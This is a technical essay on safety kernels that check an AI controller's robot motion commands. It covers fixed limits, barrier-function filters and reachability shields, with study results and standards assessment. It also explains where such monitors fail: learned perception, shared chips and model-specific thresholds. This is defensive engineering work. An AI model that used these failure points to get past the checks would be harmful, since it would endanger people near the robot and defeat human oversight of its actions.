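**The kernel has to be small enough to verify.** It should therefore leave out rules that do not concern safety. Ammann excluded the minimum time for a green light, because ending green early is not dangerous and an emergency vehicle may require it. A rule against scratching parcels similarly belongs in the robot's ordinary software, where it cannot delay or block a necessary stop.

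**The kernel's inputs have to be trustworthy.** Even a correct speed check is unreliable if the speed measurement is wrong. In the F3269 architecture, an input manager checks unassured data for consistency before the monitor uses it. If the kernel and the AI controller both get a person's position from the same camera software, one error can lead the controller to propose a movement that would hit the person and the kernel to approve it.

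**A fallback motion must always be available.** Before the kernel approves a command, it must therefore verify that the robot could still stop safely afterwards. Near the edge of a loading dock, for example, a speed within the general limit may leave too little room to brake.

### One command from the model to the motors

Suppose the AI controller proposes swinging the warehouse robot's gripper into the aisle at 1.0 m/s. The kernel first checks that the command is complete, recent and within the joint limits. It then compares the measured distance to the person with the separation required at that speed. The figures below use the values from the earlier separation example, and the 0.1-second reaction time includes the kernel's calculation time.

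| Distance to the person | What the kernel does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Passes the command unchanged | 1.0 m/s requires 1.15 m |
| 1.0 m | Trims the speed to 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s requires 0.98 m |
| 0.4 m | Replaces the command with braking | Even an arm that is barely moving requires 0.42 m |

When the kernel trims a command, it has to slow all the joints in proportion. If it slows the shoulder but not the elbow, the gripper leaves the path that the kernel checked and may swing closer to the person. The kernel should also report the change to the AI controller. Otherwise, the controller's next command might be based on a position that the arm has not yet reached.

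The drives then carry out the approved command, and the kernel compares the measured motion with that command. If a faulty drive moves the arm too fast, sending the drive a slower command may not slow the arm. The kernel therefore needs a separate line to the drive's safe torque off function so that it can cut the power.

A motion that passes these checks may still be the wrong one, and Gill-Lakhowal points out that a safe action can be unauthorised. The robot might be taking the wrong crate, or its operator might have withdrawn permission for the task.

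### Three arrangements

How important the kernel is to a person's safety depends on where engineers put it, what inputs it uses and what other safeguards the robot has.

In **arrangement A**, the kernel runs on the robot's ordinary computer, next to the AI controller. Separately certified stopping and separation functions have their own sensors and act on the drives directly. If the kernel fails, these functions still protect people.

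In **arrangement B**, the kernel is itself the safety function and runs on safety-rated hardware, for example on two processors that compare their results. No other function has to catch its errors.

In **arrangement C**, the kernel relies on learned perception, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images. The kernel's rules may be simple and verified, but it applies them to the network's output even when that output is wrong.

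The table shows what three failures mean for someone near the robot. It assumes that B and C have no separate certified safeguard.

| Failure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI model commands a dangerous motion | The kernel refuses it; if it does not, the certified functions stop the robot | The kernel refuses it | The kernel refuses it only if the network has located the person correctly |
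| The kernel approves a dangerous motion | The certified functions stop the robot | The robot may hit the person | The robot may hit the person |
| The kernel's computer freezes | The certified functions stop the robot if the person comes too close | The hardware detects the fault and stops the robot | On an ordinary computer, the robot may keep moving unless the drives brake when commands cease |

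Ammann's traffic light is an early example of A. American traffic lights already had a separate hardware monitor, which required a total delay of at least 2.6 seconds before a conflicting direction turned green. Ammann proposed adding a kernel inside the controller, where it could use the delays chosen for each junction. If a junction needed 6 seconds, the kernel would reject a 5-second delay that the hardware would accept. The hardware could detect a short circuit that lit two green lights at once, even if the controller's commands were all correct.

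On a robot, the kernel in A can similarly apply finer rules than the certified functions do and slow the arm early enough to avoid many protective stops. But it cannot shorten the certified separation distance, so it will not let people work closer to the robot.

The separation in A must also hold in practice. If the warehouse robot's ordinary computer selected the scanner's protective field, a software error could leave the certified scanner monitoring the wrong area. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* describes Canada's rule that nuclear power plants must completely separate safety systems from control systems.

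B allows closer cooperation than A because the kernel can calculate the distance for the robot's actual motion, but mistakes in the kernel become dangerous. For example, if an integrator fits a longer gripper and forgets to change the setting, both processors will calculate the same wrong distance.

Safety-rated hardware does not solve the main problem in C. If the network fails to detect a worker kneeling behind a crate, both processors can work perfectly and still approve a motion towards the worker. A designer can get much of the benefit of learned perception by adding it to A instead, where the certified functions remain in force. The network could then slow or stop the robot but could not shorten a protective field.

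A is the sensible starting point for the warehouse robot because certified scanners, safety controllers and drives already exist, and the maker can improve the kernel without making anyone's safety depend on it.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems do not always fit one arrangement, because many papers describe a kernel's logic but do not specify the hardware.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use Simplex to keep mobile robots safely on their path. Their high-performance controller learned by imitating examples. Simplex can let such a controller run only while the safe controller could still recover, so a single cautious safe controller restricts the robot heavily. The researchers therefore provide several and switch between them according to the situation. The system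 remained safe when they introduced faults, and it shielded the learned controller. This logic doesn't depend on learned perception and could suit A or, on safety-rated hardware, B. Keeping to a path does not by itself protect someone who steps onto it, so a robot would still need separation monitoring.

*Linux for Safety A System Level View* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, proposes leaving standard Linux largely unchanged and adding safety mechanisms that engineers can qualify under ISO standards. These mechanisms support safety monitors that run beside unqualified code. The aim is to update Linux quickly without repeating the safety work for all of it. This points towards B on a shared computer, if the monitors reach the required grade. The hard part is preventing interference between programs, and NVIDIA's slides discuss how one program can overwrite the memory of another with a different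 safety grade.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) combines a formally verified safety layer with a machine-learning layer. Unlike earlier designs, it lets the two layers exchange information in both directions, to improve performance while preserving the formal guarantees. It is closest to B, but could become more like C depending on what the safety layer accepts. If the learned layer reports an additional obstacle, the robot only becomes more cautious, but if it could make the safety layer ignore one, a person's safety would depend on the learned layer.

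*Pre-VLA* (2026) is built for vision-language-action models, the kind of AI controller in the warehouse robot. It screens each short sequence of proposed actions before the robot carries it out. The check appears to be a learned model, which puts it in C, because the paper discusses how an imbalance can make the model overconfident or indecisive near safety boundaries. It may catch many bad actions that a simple speed limit would allow, such as grasping a knife by the handle and pointing the blade at someone, but it cannot replace a certified stop.

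The robot on the South Korean motor production line, described earlier, is also in C because a neural network estimated where the obstacles were. Google DeepMind's models can detect people and stop a robot, but they do not have a kernel in this sense because the model that might fail also issues the stop.

One appeal of all these designs is that a company could replace the AI model without reassessing the kernel. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this separation the promise of the architecture, but argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks it. Engineers can also easily lose the separation by accident. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda that uses Simplex as its run-time layer, uses testing to identify the failures to watch for and set the thresholds for intervening.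 If those thresholds come from one model's mistakes, a retrained model may make different mistakes that the kernel does not catch. A limit based on the robot's brakes and the person's distance avoids this problem because it stays the same whichever model is in control.

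## How a kernel decides whether a motion is safe

A kernel can check a proposed motion using only the arm's current speed, or it can calculate every position a nearby person could reach before the arm stops. The table lists three methods, from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Inputs | Computation | Output | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | The robot's own position, speed and force | Compare each value with a set maximum | The same command, a reduced one or a stop | The limit does not suit the tool, the load or where people are |
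| Control barrier function | Positions and speeds of the robot and nearby objects | Find the permitted command closest to the proposed one | A corrected command, which may change the robot's path | No permitted command exists, or the robot cannot follow it quickly enough |
| Reachability check | Positions of the robot and people, their highest speed, the sensor error and a model of the robot's braking | Check that the robot could stop before anyone could reach it | The proposed motion, or a braking motion verified earlier | A person, a sensor or the robot exceeds the assumed limits |

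### Fixed limits

A kernel with fixed limits might keep the arm below shoulder height, its speed below 0.32 m/s and its force below a set value. A limit on kinetic energy can cover both mass and speed. *ContactRL* (2025), a study of robots that learn to work in contact with people, caps the kinetic energy of a small arm at 0.30 J. With the study's mass of 0.93 kg, ½mv² ≤ 0.30 J gives a top speed of 0.80 m/s. If the learned controller commands a higher speed, the filter reduces the velocity to the nearest value within the cap.

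Whether 0.30 J is low enough depends on the tool. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* sets a limit of 0.49 J for blunt contact with a hand, but only 0.02 J if a sharp edge traps the hand. Kim and colleagues checked their soldering robot against the blunt limits, which do not cover a sharp or hot tool. The robot's peak of 0.295 J was 60% of the blunt limit for a hand.

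A fixed speed limit has to be low enough for the worst case at all times. At 0.32 m/s, a 1.5 m swing takes 4.7 seconds instead of 1.5 seconds, even when the warehouse is empty.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the limit depend on the situation. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to a person minus a minimum clearance. The kernel then permits only commands that satisfy

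**dh/dt ≥ −αh**

where α is a positive constant. While h is large, it may shrink quickly. As h approaches zero, it may shrink only slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The condition implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so if h starts positive, it never becomes negative. With α = 2 per second, the margin takes at least 0.35 seconds to halve.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined this condition with a controller's performance goals in one small optimisation. A kernel above an AI controller typically uses a simpler form:

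**minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh**

Here, u_AI is the command the AI controller proposes and u is the command the kernel sends. If the proposed command satisfies the condition, the kernel sends it unchanged.

Suppose h is the distance to the person minus 0.42 m, the clearance a barely moving arm needs, and α is 2 per second. The AI controller proposes moving the arm towards the person at 1.0 m/s.

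| Distance | h | Limit if the person stands still | Limit if the person approaches at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.08 m | 2.16 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.68 m | 1.36 m/s | The arm must back away at 0.24 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.28 m | 0.56 m/s | The arm must back away at 1.04 m/s |

This simple filter assumes that the arm responds at once. If the person is standing 1.1 m away, the filter allows the full 1.0 m/s. If the person then starts walking, the arm suddenly has to reverse, which takes almost 0.4 seconds at the braking force in the earlier examples, plus the reaction time. The filter's condition may also have no solution, for example if the arm has to back away and there is a shelf behind it.

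A better h includes the braking distance and the possibility that the person starts to walk. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, covers limits on the motors and cases where a command affects h only indirectly, as when it sets the acceleration. The choice of α also affects how hard the arm must brake. At the filter's limit, an arm approaching a stationary person at 1.0 m/s has to slow down at α × 1.0 m/s. With α = 10 per second, that is 10 m/s², three times the example arm's maximum deceleration.

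The filter restricts only the part of the motion that reduces h. Suppose the arm is moving at 0.8 m/s towards someone and 0.6 m/s sideways, and the condition permits only 0.3 m/s towards them. The nearest permitted command keeps the full sideways speed, so the arm swerves. This can take the arm around a fixed obstacle, but it also takes it off the path the AI controller planned. The robot can also get stuck before it reaches its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) identifies this problem in its title.

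### Reachability checks

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020) defines a person's forward reachable set as the set of all states the person could be in after a given time. If someone can move at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction, then after 0.4 seconds any part of their body could be up to 0.64 m from where it started.

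Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich built a system called SARA shield on this idea. In its simplest version, it repeats these steps every few milliseconds:

1. The kernel reads the measured positions of the person and the robot, and allows for the largest possible error and delay.
2. It takes the next short piece of the proposed motion and adds a complete braking motion along the same path.
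3. It calculates all the space that each part of the person's body could occupy until the robot has stopped.
4. It calculates all the space that each part of the arm could sweep through in that time, with a margin for inaccurate control.
5. If the two spaces never overlap, the robot carries out the short piece and the kernel stores the braking motion that follows it.
6. If they overlap, the kernel rejects the new piece and the robot carries out the braking motion stored in the previous cycle.
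7. The kernel keeps checking during braking, so the robot can resume as soon as a new motion passes.

The proof of safety is by induction. The robot starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. Suppose that in some cycle the kernel has a verified braking motion. If the next piece of motion passes the check, it is safe to carry out and comes with a new verified braking motion. If it fails, the robot uses the braking motion it already has, which ends in a standstill. Either way, the robot enters the next cycle at rest or with a verified way of stopping, so the same reasoning applies. The kernel never has to find a new safe motion at the last moment, whereas a controller that uses a barrier function may have to and may fail to find one.

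The warehouse robot's arm needs 1.15 m of separation at its full speed of 1.0 m/s. The person is 1.5 m away, which leaves 0.35 m to spare, so the kernel accepts the motion.

If the person keeps walking towards the arm and a cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, the gap shrinks by about 5 cm per cycle. At 1.15 m, the kernel can barely accept the next piece. One cycle later, at 1.1 m, it rejects the next one, and the robot starts the stored braking motion. The arm still stops in time if its 0.1-second reaction time includes one cycle, because the previous check already allowed for this approach. If the arm had been at rest and the person standing 1.1 m away, the kernel could have accepted a slower swing of up to 0.94 m/s.

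The proof does not cover someone who steps out from behind a shelf 1.1 m from the moving arm, because no earlier check included them. The kernel therefore has to treat any space its sensors cannot see as possibly occupied.

### Reachability shields near people

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) tested such a shield on a simulated robot arm that learned by trial and error. The learned controller chose a new target five times a second, and the shield checked the motion 250 times a second, taking about 0.5 milliseconds per check. The simulated person's movements came from recordings of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench.

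With random targets, the unshielded controller hit the person dangerously in about 20% of episodes, and the shielded one never did. Both reached the target in about 65% of episodes. In a second test, the person blocked the direct route. The unshielded controller never learned to reach the target, and late in training it still hit the person in about a quarter of episodes. The shielded one learned to go around the person, perhaps because collisions no longer cut its attempts short.

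Frequent emergency braking makes a robot less useful. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) describes a method that changes the learned controller's action in advance if it might trigger the fallback. With this method, the robot needed few emergency interventions and still had no safety violations.

The later SARA shield also permits contact if the arm's energy is low enough for the body part and tool involved. It applies the limits for a trapped person only where it finds that the arm could trap the person against a table or another part of the robot.

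To measure how much each rule reduces productivity, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary robot. They then replayed the 30 recordings and calculated how much of its route the robot would have completed under each rule.

| Rule | Share of the route completed with a blunt tool | Computing time per check |
|---|---|---|
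| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 7% | 0.09 ms |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% | 0.12 ms |
| Reachability check, with a stop before any contact | 59% | 0.15 ms |
| Reachability check, with the limits for a trapped person everywhere | 82% | 0.36 ms |
| Reachability check, with higher limits where trapping is impossible | 93% | 0.41 ms |

The more the kernel calculates, the less it has to slow the robot down, and even the most complex check takes under half a millisecond on average. People may behave differently beside a moving robot, but a test on a real arm gave similar results, with 94% for the last rule and 56% for a stop before any contact. The researchers also drove the arm into a force-measuring device 100 times, using four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit.

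### Filters over vision-language-action models

A controller trained with a safety filter can adapt to it. A vision-language-action model usually learns from demonstrations recorded without a filter, so a filter that makes the robot swerve can put it in positions absent from the model's training data.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoided this by only slowing or stopping the arm along its planned path. They tested controllers trained on demonstrations, including a small vision-language-action model called SmolVLA, on a real arm. The arm took blocks from a moving hand, put a fork into the mouth of a printed face, and sorted blocks while a person removed some of them. They ran 30 trials for each combination of task and controller.

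Without the braking filter, the robots violated the safety limits 56% of the time. A violation meant that the arm could have hit the person too hard, whether or not it did. With the filter there were no violations, and task success was 80%, compared with 79% without it. In the sorting task, success was only 43% with a barrier function, because it pushed the arm into unfamiliar positions, and 80% with the braking filter. Each check took 0.20 milliseconds with the braking filter and 0.64 milliseconds with the barrier function.

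These results do not show that braking is always better. Waiting works when a person is in the way, because the person usually moves on, but it does not help with a fixed obstacle such as a vase on a table. Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work, and barrier functions have done well with them.

*VLSA* (2025) added a barrier function to existing vision-language-action models that keeps the gripper away from an ellipsoid enclosing the most dangerous obstacle. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extended the protection to the whole arm and anything it holds. It calculates the barrier function, h, from a three-dimensional map of the surroundings by solving Poisson's equation, which gives a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. Processing a map with 1 cm cells throughout took 262 milliseconds. Using 1 cm cells only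 around the task and 3 cm cells elsewhere cut this to 8.5 milliseconds.

The researchers compared the filters in 1,600 simulated episodes per method, all with the model π0.5:

| Filter | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

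Both filters raised overall task success, because an unfiltered robot often failed its task by hitting something. VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks. VLSA also had an advantage in the comparison because it was told which obstacle to avoid.

VLPSA had collisions in 8.8% of episodes, although its barrier function should in principle prevent them. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the collisions to obstacles the cameras missed, held objects that slipped in the gripper and flaws in the simulator's contact model. They also ran the filter on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The arm completed two pick-and-place tasks, and the barrier function's value, h, stayed positive throughout.

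*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests a barrier function as a safety filter for the gripper, wrist and forearm. The object to avoid moved in most of the simulated tests. With the filter, collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes, and task success changed little, from 62.9% to 61.4%. The calculation took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A small real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

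Agarwal describes the reduction as an empirical result, because the real system does not meet the assumptions of the proof. If the optimisation has no solution, the program carries out the AI controller's original command, whereas a safety function would have to stop the robot. In six of 624 episodes in one test, the filter also protected the wrong object after a vision-language model misnamed the hazard.

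A filter can also learn what counts as unsafe from data and a spoken instruction. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that such filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high in two tasks when the filters used camera images.

Most of this evidence concerns objects rather than people. The moving hazards in Agarwal's simulations travelled at 50 mm/s, 1/32 of walking speed. The strongest results near people come from Römer and colleagues' 120 filtered trials. If each lasted about half a minute, as the sorting trials did, they total roughly an hour of operation. An hour without a violation is almost no evidence that the failure rate is as low as one in a million hours, so the case for these shields depends on the proof and its assumptions.

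### What the proofs assume

The required separation depends on how fast the person is assumed to move. The 2022 shield used speeds of up to 2.0 m/s, the standard figure for hands, whereas the later SARA shield used the walking speed of 1.6 m/s for every body part. At 2.0 m/s, the warehouse robot would need 1.31 m of separation instead of 1.15 m, so a motion with someone 1.2 m away would pass the check at 1.6 m/s but fail it at 2.0 m/s.

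Tests can leave out the cases that would violate this assumption. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) connected SARA shield to cameras and estimated at most 9.5×10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just inside the range for PL d. They had removed all recordings in which someone moved faster than 2.0 m/s. They also assumed that a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. At a busy packing bench, a person might be in its path for 23 minutes an hour, which would make the rate roughly ten times as high.

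Every shield also relies on a maximum sensor error and delay. The SARA shield experiments used a motion-tracking system, which a warehouse is unlikely to have. The cameras are more practical, but processing took about 66 milliseconds. If this delay were added to the example's reaction time, the separation distance would increase by 17 cm.

The kernel's model of the robot must also be accurate. If worn brakes lost a fifth of their force, the arm would need a separation of 1.31 m, the same increase as for the faster person. Even with correct logic, the kernel would still approve motions at 1.15 m because its model would use the original braking force.

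### Checking the model against the real robot

Engineers can test the assumptions about the robot with reachset conformance testing, in which they record how the real robot moves and compare the recordings with the range of motion the model predicts. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, add just enough uncertainty to the model for this range to enclose every measurement. A safety proof that holds for the whole range then also holds for everything the engineers recorded. Tang and Althoff demonstrated the method on two robots with three joints each.

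*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analysed what happens to a barrier function's guarantee when the real system deviates from its model.

Conformance testing is a good way to address doubts about the robot model, as long as the recordings include the difficult cases. For the warehouse robot, these would be stops with the heaviest crate, at full reach and with brakes near the end of their life. The kernel could also monitor every ordinary stop and lower the speed limit if the arm travels farther than predicted.

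No such test can establish how fast a person might move. A designer can only assume a higher speed and accept more stops, or make the arm light and slow enough that a mistake causes little harm. Separately certified scanners, as in arrangement A, have the same problem if their protective fields are sized for the same walking speed.

### Contact with a robot that has stopped

A proof of safety may still allow the person and the robot to touch. Thumm and Althoff's shield guarantees only that the robot has stopped before anyone can reach it. In about 10% of the episodes with random targets, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which the researchers counted as a "safe collision". *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots around people, offers the same rule and another that slows the arm to 5 mm/s before contact. SARA shield allows faster contact within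 its energy limits, but assumes that the person does not actively move into a harmful collision.

This definition is sensible for a moving machine because a stationary arm usually does far less damage than a swinging one, but people can still hurt themselves by walking into a stopped arm. The earlier contact formula gives a force of about 1,600 N, almost six times the short-term limit, when someone walks chest-first into a rigidly braked arm at 1.6 m/s. The formula is crude at such forces, and walking into a steel post would give the same result. Unlike a post, however, an arm can stop at chest height in the middle of an aisle that was clear a second earlier.

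The arm may also be holding something sharp when it stops. The kernel then has no safer command to give, so only the design of the arm and gripper can protect the person.

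## Assessing a safety kernel against the standards

No robot safety standard in force in December 2026 appears to name a safety kernel for an AI controller. ISO's published clause titles for ISO 10218-1:2025 include speed and separation monitoring and software-based limiting of motion, but none mentions AI. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024) comes closest. Its scope includes conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and one clause covers a "supervision function with constraints" that keeps a system within safe limits. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim conformity with it.

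An assessor would therefore probably treat a kernel like any other programmable safety function. The basic steps are settled practice: listing the hazards, setting a level for each safety function, calculating failure rates, controlling the software development process and testing with deliberate faults. It is an inference that the same evidence would be enough when an AI controller issues the commands. The least settled points are how to show that a large model on the same chip cannot interfere with the kernel, what a general-purpose robot's "defined task" is, and which updates need a new assessment.

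### Hazards, safety functions and required levels

For the warehouse robot, the designer might start with this list:

| Hazard | Safety function | Required level | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm swings into someone in an open aisle | Separation monitoring and protective stop | PL d | Certified scanner, safety controller and drives, or a kernel in place of the controller |
| The base drives into someone | Protective stop, with a scanner field that matches the speed | PL d | Scanner, safety controller and drives |
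| The arm traps a hand at the packing bench | Speed limit of 0.32 m/s | PL d | Speed monitoring in the drives |
| The gripper drops a crate on a foot | Release only at permitted places and heights | PL c | Safety controller, with a gripper that springs hold closed |
| The robot restarts with someone on its base | Manual reset after a jam | PL d | Safety controller |
| Another safeguard fails | Emergency stop | PL c | Button, safety controller and drives |

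The levels for the arm's protective stop, the speed limit and the emergency stop are the defaults in ISO 10218-2. The others come from the risk graph. ISO 10218-1 marks the legal requirements on mobility as "Not covered", so the designer has to work out the base's level separately. The dropped crate is rated PL c on the assumption that it causes an injury that normally heals, such as a broken toe. A crate heavy enough to maim someone would raise the level to PL e.

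Speed and separation monitoring is the only function that benefits much from a safety kernel, because the permissible speed changes with the distance between the robot and the person. The other functions compare a measurement with a limit or respond to a switch, which certified hardware already does well.

In arrangement A, the kernel runs on an ordinary computer above certified safety functions and performs none of the functions in the table. The assessor mainly has to check that the kernel cannot cancel a stop, select the wrong scanner field or change the safety controller's settings. In arrangement B, the kernel replaces the safety controller for the first function and needs the full assessment. Arrangement C adds learned perception, which requires further evidence.

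### Whether the inputs are good enough

A kernel in arrangement B needs the speed and position of each joint, the distance to the nearest person, and the size and weight of whatever the arm is holding. Each input has to be as reliable as the function that depends on it.

Joint speeds and positions are the easiest inputs, because drives with safety functions can supply checked values. Distance is harder, because a safety scanner's certificate typically covers the on/off signals for its protective fields but not the distance measurements it also sends out for navigation. A kernel that used those measurements would be relying on uncertified data.

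One solution is to give the scanner several fields and use them as distance steps. With the earlier figures, the arm could move at 0.25 m/s when the 0.57 m field is clear, at 0.5 m/s when the 0.75 m field is clear, and at the full 1.0 m/s when the 1.15 m field is clear. With someone 1.0 m away, the arm would be limited to 0.5 m/s, although a continuous measurement would allow 0.8 m/s. This sacrifices some speed, but the kernel needs only signals that the certificate covers.

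If the scanner's connection freezes while the aisle is empty, the kernel could keep reading "clear" after someone walks in. Each message therefore needs a counter and a time limit so that the kernel can detect old data.

Settings such as the gripper length are inputs too, and ISO 10218-1 has clauses on setting the tool position, the payload and the parameters of safety functions. The designer could also have the robot touch a reference point after each tool change, so that early contact would reveal a gripper 20 cm longer than its setting.

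### The longest response time

The separation distance depends on the longest possible delay, but research papers usually report an average or a value that covers most cases. Agarwal's filter took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cases. At 50 checks a second, one check every two seconds would take longer than that, on average.

Engineers can estimate a program's worst-case running time by analysing the longest path through its code, or by timing it under heavy load and adding a margin. Both methods are difficult on modern processors, where the same code takes much longer if its data are not in the cache.

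A deadline is easier to enforce. Suppose the kernel reads its inputs at the start of each 20-millisecond cycle and, at the end, sends the drives an approval that expires after another 20 milliseconds.

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects the person | 80 ms |
| The kernel finishes a cycle that began just before the detection | 20 ms |
| The kernel runs the next cycle and refuses, and its last approval expires | 20 ms |
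| The drives start to brake | 10 ms |
| **Total** | **130 ms** |

The earlier example allowed 100 milliseconds, so the required separation grows by 8 cm, from 1.15 m to 1.23 m. Because approvals expire, a crash or a slow calculation causes a needless stop instead of a collision. The timer must be in the drives or in separate safety hardware, because a timer on the kernel's computer could freeze with it.

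### Fault detection and the failure rate

The stop chain in the earlier example had a PFH, or average rate of dangerous failures per hour, of 1.7×10⁻⁷. That is within the range for PL d. Suppose the maker inserts an ordinary computer between the scanner and the drives, so that the stop works only if the computer does. For a control system that nobody developed as safety-related, IEC 61508-1 does not let designers claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Even with that best permitted figure, the total is:

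**1.7×10⁻⁷ + 1×10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.02×10⁻⁵ per hour**

This dangerous failure rate is in the range for PL a. The computer accounts for 98% of it, so better scanners or drives would hardly reduce it. A fleet of 1,000 robots in continuous use would have about 89 dangerous failures a year instead of 1.5.

Fault detection can reduce the computer's share of the dangerous failure rate, because under IEC 61508 a dangerous failure that diagnostic tests detect does not count if the robot then stops in time.

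| Kernel computer | Its contribution | Total PFH | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In series, no fault detection | 1×10⁻⁵ | 1.02×10⁻⁵ | PL a |
| In series, 90% of dangerous failures detected | 1×10⁻⁶ | 1.17×10⁻⁶ | PL c |
| In series, 99% detected | 1×10⁻⁷ | 2.7×10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| Above an intact certified chain | None | 1.7×10⁻⁷ | PL d |

The tests would have to detect about 97% of the computer's dangerous failures for it to stay under the limit of 4.43×10⁻⁷ that ISO 10218-1 sets for simpler structures. An ordinary computer could hardly achieve this, because the tests run on the same processor that may be faulty. The usual solution is a safety controller that has two processors that compare results, a watchdog timer with its own clock, and a second way to cut the power.

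Such controllers are slower than the computers researchers use, but they may be fast enough. The most complex reachability check in the SARA shield experiments took 0.41 milliseconds on average. On a processor 20 times slower, it would take about 8 milliseconds, leaving about 12 milliseconds of a 20-millisecond cycle.

In arrangement A, the last row of the table, the kernel leaves the chain's figure unchanged. The designer cannot use the kernel to claim PL e because the ordinary computer has no performance level of its own and may depend on the same scanner as the chain.

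### The software process

ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, require a written specification, staged design, reviews and tests. For a kernel, the specification has to put each rule in measurable terms, such as "Withhold approval within 20 milliseconds if the 0.75 m field is occupied and the arm is moving faster than 0.25 m/s", because a rule like "Keep a safe distance" is too vague to test.

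ISO 13849-1 distinguishes embedded software, which users are not meant to modify, from application software, which contains the logic and limits for a particular installation. The kernel's checking algorithm would probably be embedded software, and the speed limit at the packing bench would be application software. An integrator could then change that limit without having the algorithm reassessed, though the new value would still need testing.

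IEC 61508-3 includes formal methods among its techniques, so a mathematical proof can be part of the evidence. The proofs for reachability shields cover only the algorithm, so developers also have to show that the finished program implements it correctly, including how it handles rounding, units and unexpected values. For example, if one module sends values in millimetres and another reads them as metres, the robot is dangerous even though the proof is valid.

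A longer program is also likely to contain more errors. At the error rate that DGUV estimates for well-written software, a 20,000-line kernel with geometry and optimisation libraries might contain 40 to 60 errors, ten times as many as a 2,000-line one. The developers also have to assess those libraries, even if someone else wrote them. For a first product, this favours fixed limits or a simple reachability check over a barrier function that needs a general-purpose solver.

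### Sharing a chip with the AI controller

Putting the kernel on the same chip as the AI controller saves a circuit board, wiring and power. But IEC 61508-3 then requires the developers to treat all the software on the chip as safety-related, unless they can show that the other software cannot interfere with the safety function. Nobody knows how to develop a vision-language-action model to that standard, so the design is acceptable only if the developers can show that the model cannot interfere.

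| Shared resource | How the model could interfere | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model's software, or a graphics processor that writes to memory directly, overwrites one of the kernel's limits | Hardware memory protection that also covers the graphics processor |
| Processor time | The model occupies the core when a check is due | A core reserved for the kernel |
| Memory connection | The model moves so much data that the kernel has to wait for its own | Separate memory, or enforced limits on traffic |
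| Power, clock and cooling | The chip slows down or resets under the model's load | Separate power and clock, and an external watchdog timer |

Separating memory and processor time is settled practice, and IEC 61508-3 has an annex on it. The connection to memory, which the kernel and the model share, is harder to separate. Suppose a check takes 6 milliseconds when the kernel runs alone but 24 when the model is busy, so it misses its deadline and the robot stops. Stopping is safe, but it may happen most often in crowded aisles, where the model has the most to process.

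Engineers can run programs that overload the connection and measure the delay, but they cannot be sure they have found the pattern that causes the longest delay. Some chips avoid much of the problem with a small, separate safety processor that has its own memory and clock. A separate safety controller is even easier to justify, because the assessor does not need to understand the AI chip. In either design, the AI controller must not have its own connection to the drives.

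### Protection against corruption

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation is new in machinery law. It covers accidental changes as well as attacks.

| Requirement in section 1.1.9 | How a kernel could meet it |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device must not create a hazard | Accept only complete commands in a fixed format, and never let them change a limit |
| Protect hardware that gives access to safety-critical software, and collect evidence of interventions in it | Disable or seal the debugging port and record each connection |
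| Identify and protect safety-critical software and data | List the program, limits and tool dimensions, accept only digitally signed versions and check them at every start |
| Identify the installed safety software at all times | Show the version of the kernel and its settings on the robot's panel |
| Collect evidence of changes to software or configuration | Write every change to a log that the AI controller cannot edit |

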